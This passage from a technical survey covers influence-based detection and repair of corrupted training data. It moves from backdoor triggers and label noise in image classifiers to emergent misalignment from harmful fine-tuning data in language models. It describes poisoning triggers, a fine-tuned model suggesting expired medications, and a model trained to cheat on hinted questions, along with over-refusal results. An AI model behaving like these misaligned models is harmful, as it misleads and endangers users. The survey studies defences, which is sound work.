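They offer two explanations for the failures. Corrupted examples may move the weights much farther than the same number of clean examples would, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. In a logistic regression on network features, they found that corrupted examples did cause larger shifts. The shift may also lie in directions that the clean data don't constrain, so gradients on clean data can't reverse it. In a linear regression, the direction of descent on clean data was nearly perpendicular to the direction needed for the repair.

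The two-weight example shows the second effect in its purest form, because the gradient of the remaining clean example never touches the wrong weight.

A repair in that situation has to use the corrupted examples, as influence-based edits do. None of the eight methods was an influence-based edit, although SSD uses the forget set to choose which weights to change. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite 2023 work by Wu and others on neural networks that process graphs, where influence-based edits reduced the effect of connections maliciously added to the graphs.

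### From one wrong prediction to a list

A developer may have no known bad examples, only a prediction that is plainly wrong. For this case, *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that produces the forget set from the trained model and one affected test input.

Ranking the training examples by their influence on the wrong prediction is a natural approach, but in practice it flags too many clean images. If the network labels a cat with a trigger as "truck", removing the trigger images from training should raise the loss on the label "truck", so their score, $\frac1n\nabla\ell_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, should be large and positive. When the network is confident in its wrong answer, however, the test gradient is small, and the scores of the responsible images may not stand out.

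Delta-Influence changes the test input and watches how the scores move:

1. Give the test image a random label and alter the image, for example by blurring it, rotating it or shifting its colours.
2. Recompute the influence score of every training example on the altered input, and subtract the original score.
3. Repeat this for several alterations.
4. Flag each training example whose score falls by more than a threshold under nearly all of them.

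Suppose the network gives the cat a probability of 0.9 of being a truck. The gradient with respect to the truck output is $0.9-1=-0.1$ if the cat is labelled "truck" and 0.9 if it is labelled "frog". Training images labelled "truck" have a negative gradient there, so changing the cat's label from "truck" to "frog" takes their contribution to the score from slightly positive to strongly negative. Li and colleagues call this drop influence collapse. Their printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make the scores of the trigger images rise, but their plots show the scores falling, as in the version given here.

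Changing only the label flagged many clean images, probably because correctly labelled trucks respond to the new label too. Changing only the image flagged fewer clean images but missed many corrupted ones, so the method needs both changes.

The tests used a ResNet-18. The corrupted data made up 1% of CIFAR-10 and 0.25% to 0.7% of CIFAR-100. Besides the corner patch, Li and colleagues tested an invisible trigger spread over the whole image, and subtle image changes that leave every label correct but cause errors on a chosen input. In each table cell, the first figure is precision, the share of flagged images that were corrupted, and the second is the share of corrupted images found.

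| Corruption | TRAK | EK-FAC | Delta-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invisible trigger | 1.4% / 70.6% | 2.9% / 100% | 13.3% / 100% |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 1.0% / 49.8% | 0.8% / 17.4% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 1.9% / 93.6% | 2.8% / 67.1% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible trigger | 0.5% / 96.8% | 0.9% / 96.8% | 2.9% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100, correct labels | 0.2% / 48.0% | 0.4% / 47.2% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
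| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 1.4% / 100% | 3.2% / 70.0% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

Delta-Influence had the best precision in every row, but most of the images it flagged were clean. For the invisible trigger on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 3,800 images to catch 500 poisoned ones. EK-FAC flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set, and TRAK flagged about half.

Li and colleagues then deleted the flagged images and retrained from scratch, so their main result shows how well each method chose images to delete, not how well an edit to the trained model would work. They counted a repair as successful if fewer than 5% of affected test images still received the wrong label. Delta-Influence succeeded in all six cases and EK-FAC in three.

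Li and colleagues also tried the list with methods that take less time than retraining. Fine-tuning on the remaining images removed the effect about as well as retraining. SSD and SCRUB removed it too, but they reduced the model's accuracy because the list contained so many clean images. The fine-tuning result seems to contradict Pawelczyk and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning fails on targeted errors even with a perfect list, but the budgets differed. Li and colleagues followed the set-up of Goel and colleagues, in which training on CIFAR-10 takes 4,000 steps and fine-tuning takes 1,000. Their fine-tuning budget was therefore 25% of the original training, compared with 10% for Pawelczyk and colleagues.

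In the second row of the table, the repair worked although the list held only 19.4% of the corrupted images. When Li and colleagues deleted the other 80.6% instead, the targeted error remained every time. They conclude that a few images cause nearly all the damage and that influence scores identify them. If so, removing a short list chosen by influence can repair a model better than removing a long random one. But the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images, and removing them may have helped change the prediction. Deleting only those clean images would have shown whether it did.

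A known corrupted training image was a less reliable starting point than a wrong prediction. On CIFAR-10 with the correct-label corruption, starting from a corrupted image found only 8.4% of the other corrupted images, and the repair failed. On CIFAR-100 it found 84.0%, and the repair succeeded.

Li and colleagues repeated the tests on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, with 10% of the images corrupted. For the corner patch, deleting the images flagged by EK-FAC also removed the effect, but left test accuracy at 68.7%, compared with 79.7% for Delta-Influence. With ten affected test images to start from, the gap narrowed, with accuracy at 75.8% for EK-FAC and 79.9% for Delta-Influence.

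### Repair without the training data

All these methods need the original training data, or statistics computed from it. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, November 2025) introduced CUTS, which needs only the trained model and a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. For label noise, a developer can make these examples by collecting ordinary images and giving them random labels.

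CUTS fine-tunes the trained weights $\hat\theta$ on the new corrupted examples, which makes the corruption worse and gives weights $\theta_{\text{worse}}$. It then moves the original weights the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\hat\theta).$$

The idea comes from task arithmetic, which treats the change in weights from training on a task as a vector that can be added or subtracted. Mozafari and colleagues assume that training on a mix of clean and corrupted data adds a clean vector and a corruption vector to the weights, and that fine-tuning further on corrupted data moves the weights roughly along the corruption vector.

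If the fine-tuning were a single step, the edit would be one step of gradient ascent on the new examples. But CUTS avoids two problems of ordinary ascent. The gradients on the new examples aren't tiny, because the network hasn't memorised their labels. The edit also can't keep accelerating away from the solution, because CUTS fixes its direction before searching for a scale.

The scale $\alpha$ still matters. In the five-number example, suppose the new bad value is 22. Fine-tuning moves the fitted value from 6 to 22, a change of 16. Subtracting 0.22 of that change gives 2.5, the right answer, but subtracting all of it gives $-10$.

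CUTS chooses the scale without any correct labels. For a trigger, it uses the smallest scale at which the network assigns at most 1% of the new trigger images to the attacker's class. For label noise, it measures how often the network predicts the same class for an image and its nearest neighbours, using the features in the last hidden layer to find the neighbours. It chooses the scale with the most agreement, after penalising scales at which the network predicts only a few classes.

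Mozafari and colleagues held out 2% of each training set, corrupted all of it in the same way as the training data, and used it as the new set. For comparison, they ran SAP and ordinary fine-tuning on the same held-out images with correct labels. The table gives test accuracy, with the share of the gap recovered in brackets. The first four rows use CLIP, a pretrained image encoder, and the last uses a ResNet-18 trained from scratch.

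| Data and noise | Before | SAP | Fine-tuning, correct labels | CUTS | Clean retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 60% | 51.9% | 72.0% (0.43) | 94.2% (0.91) | 91.8% (0.86) | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 83.1% | 81.4% (−0.11) | 96.4% (0.87) | 95.5% (0.81) | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 40% | 72.5% | 75.8% (0.19) | 82.7% (0.59) | 83.1% (0.61) | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 24.9% | 28.5% (0.06) | 74.3% (0.80) | 64.9% (0.65) | 86.9% |
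| CIFAR-10, symmetric 40%, from scratch | 60.0% | 67.1% (0.26) | 69.2% (0.34) | 65.8% (0.21) | 87.4% |

CUTS recovered most of the lost accuracy in the pretrained networks without any correct labels. Fine-tuning on about 1,000 correctly labelled images did better at the highest noise rates, so a developer who can label that many images should try fine-tuning first.

Averaged over all the tests with CLIP, CUTS recovered 69.4% of the gap, more than fine-tuning. Part of that lead comes from cases where the corruption did little damage. On CIFAR-100 with 10% noise, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 87.1%, while clean retraining reached 90.2%, so fine-tuning counts as recovering $-55\%$ of the gap.

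Mozafari and colleagues included a control that Tan and colleagues' deletion test lacked. They subtracted a random change of the same size as the edit in each layer, and the accuracy of the pretrained networks hardly changed. The gains therefore come from the direction of the edit. Networks trained from scratch were much harder to repair, with an average recovery of 34.7%, and the random change badly damaged most of them. This fits earlier work, which found that weight changes for different tasks interfere less after large-scale pretraining.

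CUTS also removed triggers from the pretrained networks. The researchers scored each method by multiplying test accuracy by the share of trigger images that the network no longer assigned to the attacker's class. CUTS averaged 90.3 and clean retraining averaged 94.5. Potion, a trigger-removal method that also uses only corrupted examples, averaged 54.5 because it ruined the networks when the corruption rate was high. Fine-tuning on clean images scored 0 because the networks still assigned every trigger image to the attacker's class.

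These tests favour CUTS in one respect, because the new examples had exactly the same kind of corruption as the training data. Someone repairing a real model has to guess the kind of corruption. On Clothing1M, where the pattern of the natural errors was unknown, Mozafari and colleagues used 1,000 images with random labels. CUTS raised accuracy from 66.42% to 69.26%, while fine-tuning on correct labels reached 71.64%.

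They also found a simpler repair for developers who still have the weights from before training on the noisy data. Test accuracy along a straight line from those starting weights to the final ones first rises as the network fits the clean examples, then falls as it fits the wrong labels. A developer can test several points along the line on a small, trustworthy validation set and keep the best one, without a list of errors or further training.

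## Harmful advice in the fine-tuning data of language models

Wrong labels mostly make an image classifier less accurate, but bad advice in the fine-tuning data of a language model can have wider effects. A model fine-tuned only on wrong career advice, or only on insecure computer code, may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, after fine-tuning on insecure code, suggested expired medications to a user who felt bored. Harmless versions of the same data do not have a comparable effect. One explanation is that a model learns to imitate harmful characters during its earlier training, and bad advice strengthens that tendency.

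In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) at the research group EleutherAI used influence scores to test whether all bad advice contributes equally. They had three data sets of wrong or unsafe advice, about cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned language models on 5,900 examples from one set at a time, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. Most of the experiments used OLMo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion weights.

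Each model answered 44 questions, ten times each, as a test of misalignment. A second language model rated every answer from 0 to 9, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned. More than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned before fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after fine-tuning on the career advice.

Computing an influence score requires a single quantity to differentiate, and here that quantity had to represent bad behaviour in general. The researchers weighted each answer's gradient by the answer's rating minus the average rating for that question. If two answers to a question score 0 and 8, their weights are $-4$ and 4. The effects of features the answers share, such as being in English, then tend to cancel out.

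### How EK-FAC approximates the Hessian

The scores also need an inverse Hessian, which Paulo and colleagues approximated with EK-FAC. McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026) explain EK-FAC in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. If $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $g\,a^\top$. The layer's curvature matrix has one entry for each pair of entries in $g\,a^\top$, equal to their product averaged over the data.

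K-FAC, the simpler method on which EK-FAC builds, treats $a$ and $g$ as independent. The average then splits into two small matrices:

$$A=\mathbb E[a\,a^\top],\qquad S=\mathbb E[g\,g^\top].$$

The product of the inverse curvature and a gradient matrix $V$ becomes $S^{-1}VA^{-1}$, which requires inverting only $A$ and $S$. The method also ignores curvature between layers.

K-FAC computes the gradients $g$ using labels sampled from the model's own predictions, whereas SSSE uses the labels in the training data. Sampling the labels gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the Hessian that treats the network's outputs as linear in the weights and so has no negative curvature.

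K-FAC's independence assumption can produce the wrong scale. Suppose a layer has one weight and the data contain two examples, one with $a=3$ and $g=1$ and the other with $a=1$ and $g=3$. The true average of $(ag)^2$ is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average of $a^2$ by the average of $g^2$, both 5, and gets 25. A weight edit based on 25 would move the weight only 36% as far as it should. EK-FAC corrects this with another pass through the data. It keeps K-FAC's directions and measures the average squared gradient along each one, which is 9 in this example.

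Paulo and colleagues also tried gradient similarity, which measures the angle between an example's gradient and the gradient of the bad behaviour without using the Hessian.

### Filtering and retraining

They then removed 1,180 of the 5,900 training examples (20%) and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. They repeated each test 12 times, with four random initialisations and three data orders. For comparison, they also ranked examples with WildGuard, a classifier that estimates how harmful a response is. The table gives the approximate results for career advice.

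| Examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | 45% |
| Random 20% | Barely changed |
| 20% most influential | 40% |
| 20% least influential | Almost 55% |
| 20% most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| 20% least harmful according to WildGuard | 47% |

EK-FAC did only slightly better than gradient similarity. Training loss and the length of an example predicted little.

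The influence scores clearly contain information about the examples, but filtering by them did little to repair the model. Every example in this data set is bad, so removing them all would return the model to its original rate of under 5%. Deleting the most influential fifth closed only about an eighth of the gap between the fine-tuned model's rate and the original rate.

The harmful examples are largely interchangeable, so the 80% left after removal can still teach the behaviour. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of them, about 295 examples, caused slightly more misalignment than fine-tuning on all 5,900. The choice of examples mattered more when the researchers trained on a small part of the data. The misalignment rate was 60% with one selection of 5% and 20% with another. They also sorted the examples by influence and trained on each tenth separately. The most influential tenth produced a misalignment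 rate about 20 percentage points higher than a random tenth did, and the least influential produced one about 20 points lower.

Examples with low influence scores can still be harmful, since training on the least influential ones still produced a misaligned model. However, that model learned the bad career advice less thoroughly. With the 20% least influential examples, the rate of bad answers on the training topic fell from about 95% to just under 80%. The scores therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches the narrow task.

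The most influential examples tend to be absurd and confident. One tells a customer service worker to explain a career gap by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. One of the least influential recommends a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience, which is unhelpful but not very dangerous. However, another language model's ratings of examples for wrongness, overconfidence and similar traits correlated only moderately with influence, and they worked less well than influence scores for choosing data.

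A ranking of training examples computed on one model also transfers imperfectly to another. Influence scores from different training runs of the same model had a rank correlation of 0.75 to 0.85, but the correlation between different models was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for the car advice and sometimes negative for the other two sets. Filtering OLMo's data with another model's scores usually changed OLMo's behaviour less than filtering it with OLMo's own scores. A developer who scores data with a smaller model to save computation may therefore delete the wrong examples.

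### Identifying bad examples and choosing which to remove

Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a mix of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect), against 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet Paulo and colleagues report that EK-FAC "can filter data better".

Both can be true because the filter removed only 20% of the data, while half of the data was bad. In a mix of 1,000 examples, all 200 that WildGuard chose would be bad, compared with 192 (96%) of the 200 that EK-FAC chose. EK-FAC's filter would still work better if its 192 bad examples each caused, on average, at least 4.2% more misalignment than WildGuard's 200. The AUC does not measure how much misalignment each bad example causes, because it treats all bad examples alike.

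The paper is slightly inconsistent about the size of EK-FAC's advantage over WildGuard. It states that WildGuard can change the misalignment rate "as well as EK-FAC", then in the next sentence that EK-FAC filters better. A figure caption in the appendix describes the rates after filtering with EK-FAC as only slightly smaller. The most cautious reading is that the two methods were nearly equal on mixed data, and that EK-FAC had a clear advantage only on data sets made up entirely of bad advice.

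Finding every bad example matters more when the filter can remove as many examples as there are bad ones. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (July 2026), Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each filtering method, they removed the 6,000 examples it chose and fine-tuned again. The methods included a probe, which is a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity, and an activation method, which compares how fine-tuning changed that activity on each example and on test questions. Another method used a language model as a judge to read each example.

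| Method of choosing | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 0 | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 12.15% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.65% |
| Language model judge | 5,837 | 0.00% |
| Exact list | 6,000 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC did little better than random removal: the difference was 1.8 points, about one standard error with 800 answers per model. The activation method removed fewer bad examples than EK-FAC but halved the misalignment rate, so EK-FAC also failed to pick the most consequential bad examples in this test. A judge works better when bad examples are easy to recognise by reading them.

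Rosser and Lee had more trouble removing ordinary habits that a model shows after fine-tuning, such as using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They scored 25,000 training documents with several methods, removed the top-scoring 10% or 25% and retrained. Except for refusals of harmful requests, this generally worked no better than removing documents at random. Most of the habits also appeared in models fine-tuned only on coding or reasoning problems. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned these habits before fine-tuning, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant-style data brings them out. If so, no small set of examples is responsible, and ranking examples by influence would be of little use.

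### Concept Influence

Ordinary influence scores trace a particular answer, so they can pick out training examples that merely share its wording or topic. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replaced the answer with a direction in the model's internal activity. Let $a_\ell(x)$ be the activity at layer $\ell$ for an input $x$, and $v$ a direction along which it grows when the model behaves in, say, an evil way. The strength of the trait is $f_v(x)=v^\top a_\ell(x)$, and its estimated change when training example $z$ is removed is

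$$\frac1n\,\nabla f_v(x)^\top H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z.$$

The examples with the most negative values teach the trait most strongly. The calculation is the same as for ordinary influence, except that it uses the gradient of the trait instead of the gradient of the loss on an answer.

One fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by encouraging violence, but its answer also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence scores traced the answer to training data about legal terms and tax relief, while Concept Influence traced it to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

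Two simplifications require neither the Hessian nor gradients. Projection Difference measures how much farther along $v$ the training response lies than the response the model would have written. Vector Filter measures only how far along $v$ the training response lies. On 1,000 examples, Vector Filter took 57 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 seconds, and Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, excluding the time to compute the inverse Hessian.

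The researchers tested these methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B with four data sets, each half harmless and half bad: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice and wrong solutions to arithmetic problems. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining substantially reduced the trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could produce a more evil model than training on the whole mix.

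Concept Influence separated the examples better than ordinary influence functions. The simplified methods were often competitive, but Vector Filter sometimes failed completely on the arithmetic data, whose topic has little to do with evil answers. For sycophancy, or flattering users, Projection Difference was the best method on two data sets.

A test on real data used OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which about 2% to 3% are toxic. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its score on a conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Fine-tuning on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same benchmark score and an evil score of 0.8, which avoided about five sixths of the rise, although the rise was small.

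### Rewriting instead of deleting

Rewriting a training example can teach a model the opposite of what the example taught, while deleting it removes only what it taught. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on the same influential examples in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They studied abstention, a model's willingness to say that it can't answer when a question is unanswerable. With EK-FAC, they ranked the fine-tuning examples of four models by how much each should strengthen abstention, and selected 2.5% of the data from either end of the ranking.

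They then deleted the selected examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions but replaced the responses with ones that either declined to answer or answered anyway. After each change, they fine-tuned again from the same starting model with the data in the same order. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak, unstable effects that sometimes went the wrong way. Rewriting the responses moved abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did.

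The influence formula suggests why rewriting a response is a stronger intervention than deleting it. In the formula, rewriting a response is the same operation as correcting a wrong label, so the size of the change depends on the gradients of both the old and the new response. If the model already fits the old response, its gradient is small and deleting it does little. An unexpected new response has a large gradient, so rewriting changes the model more, regardless of how well the scores predict the effect of deletion.

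The researchers repeated the test for refusals of harmful requests on OLMo2-7B. In the table, higher is better in every column. Giving extra weight to the "top-ranked" examples should strengthen refusal, while giving it to the "bottom-ranked" examples should weaken it.

| Change to 2.5% of the data | Harmful prompts, WildJailbreak | Harmful prompts, HarmBench | Harmless prompts, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts, XSTest |
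|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.644 | 0.516 |
| Delete bottom-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.664 | 0.516 |
| Rewrite top-ranked to refuse | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.764 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to refuse | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.684 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite top-ranked to comply | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.288 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random examples to comply | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.308 | 0.444 |

Deleting examples again changed little. Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals improved safety, while rewriting random ones barely did. Safety was much easier to damage than to improve, and on WildJailbreak random examples damaged it almost as much as influential ones.

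Luo and colleagues interpret the lower XSTest score as a sign that the model now refuses too many harmless requests, but two other results make this less certain. The score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts rose after the same change, and rewriting examples to comply, which should reduce refusals, lowered the XSTest score just as much.

Rewriting does not always work. Rosser and Lee removed the bold formatting from their training data, and the fine-tuned model used bold text as often as before.

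### Weight edits for language models

The filtering and rewriting experiments above all retrained a model on the changed data. Diff-In's edit for wrong GSM8K answers instead changed a trained language model's weights directly, and several newer methods do the same.

K-FADE (McKinney et al.) comes closest to the influence formula. It multiplies the average gradient of the forget set by an inverse Gauss-Newton Hessian, fitted to the retain set with K-FAC or EK-FAC, and moves the weights in that direction. The Newton step for deletion has the same direction but a different length. K-FADE scales each step to change the model's predictions on the retain set by an amount that the user must tune.

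In a test on hazardous knowledge, the forget set contained documents about biology and computer security. Eight editing steps reduced the accuracy of a model with seven billion weights from 64.3% to 30.1% on questions about dangerous biology, and from 44.7% to 27.7% on cyberattack questions, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. The test had no retrained model for comparison because its goal was to suppress a subject, whichever documents had taught it. Fine-tuning the edited model for 200 more steps restored nearly all the biology knowledge, though applying the same edit again removed some of it.

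The comparison with retraining used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on all the authors and then tried to delete 10% of them. Forget quality is the p-value of a test for differences between the edited and retrained models on the deleted authors, so a value near 1 means no difference was detected. The last column shows how closely answers about the other authors match the correct wording.

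| Method | Forget quality | General usefulness | Answers about retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Gradient ascent | Below 0.001 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| SimNPO | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| K-FADE | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

On the deleted authors, a single K-FADE step matched the retrained model far better than did SimNPO, a recent method that limits gradient ascent. But it also damaged much of what the model should have kept, and the measure of general usefulness doesn't show most of this damage. When asked one question about a deleted author, the edited model did little more than repeat a name, while a retrained model gave a fluent wrong answer. The table shows each method at its best setting, chosen partly by forget quality, which a developer can't compute without the retrained model. Fitting EK-FAC took about as long as retraining, although K-FAC was faster.

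Other methods use influence to choose or weight examples, then edit the model with simpler updates. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) describes a defence for text summarisation models that an attacker has trained to write, for example, negative summaries of positive documents. The defence takes the 20% of training examples with the largest influence, filters them by meaning and applies gradient ascent to the trained model. *RapidUn* (2025) uses influence between the forget set and the retain set to weight each example during unlearning.

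A developer can also train the bad behaviour away without influence scores. He et al. trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. This raised the rate at which GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint, on questions it could otherwise answer, from 26.1% to 70.3%. Gradient ascent on the examples that had taught the cheating, combined with ordinary training on examples without hints, lowered the rate to 44.7%. Fine-tuning instead on 1,000 new questions with hints and correct answers lowered it to 5.9%. The best method, a form of reinforcement learning that starts some answers partway through a bad response, lowered it to 2.0%.

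In a smaller model, the same gradient ascent nearly eliminated the cheating, but the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly. So when the bad behaviour has an identifiable trigger, training on new examples of the right behaviour can work better than unlearning the bad examples, even with a complete list of them. Emergent misalignment has no such trigger, and He and colleagues had to use general safety data to treat it.

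Nobody appears to have tested an influence-based weight edit on an emergently misaligned model. The mixed data sets would suit such a test, since a model fine-tuned on the good half alone would be the target for the edit. As with GSM8K, the simplest baseline would be to discard the LoRA weights.
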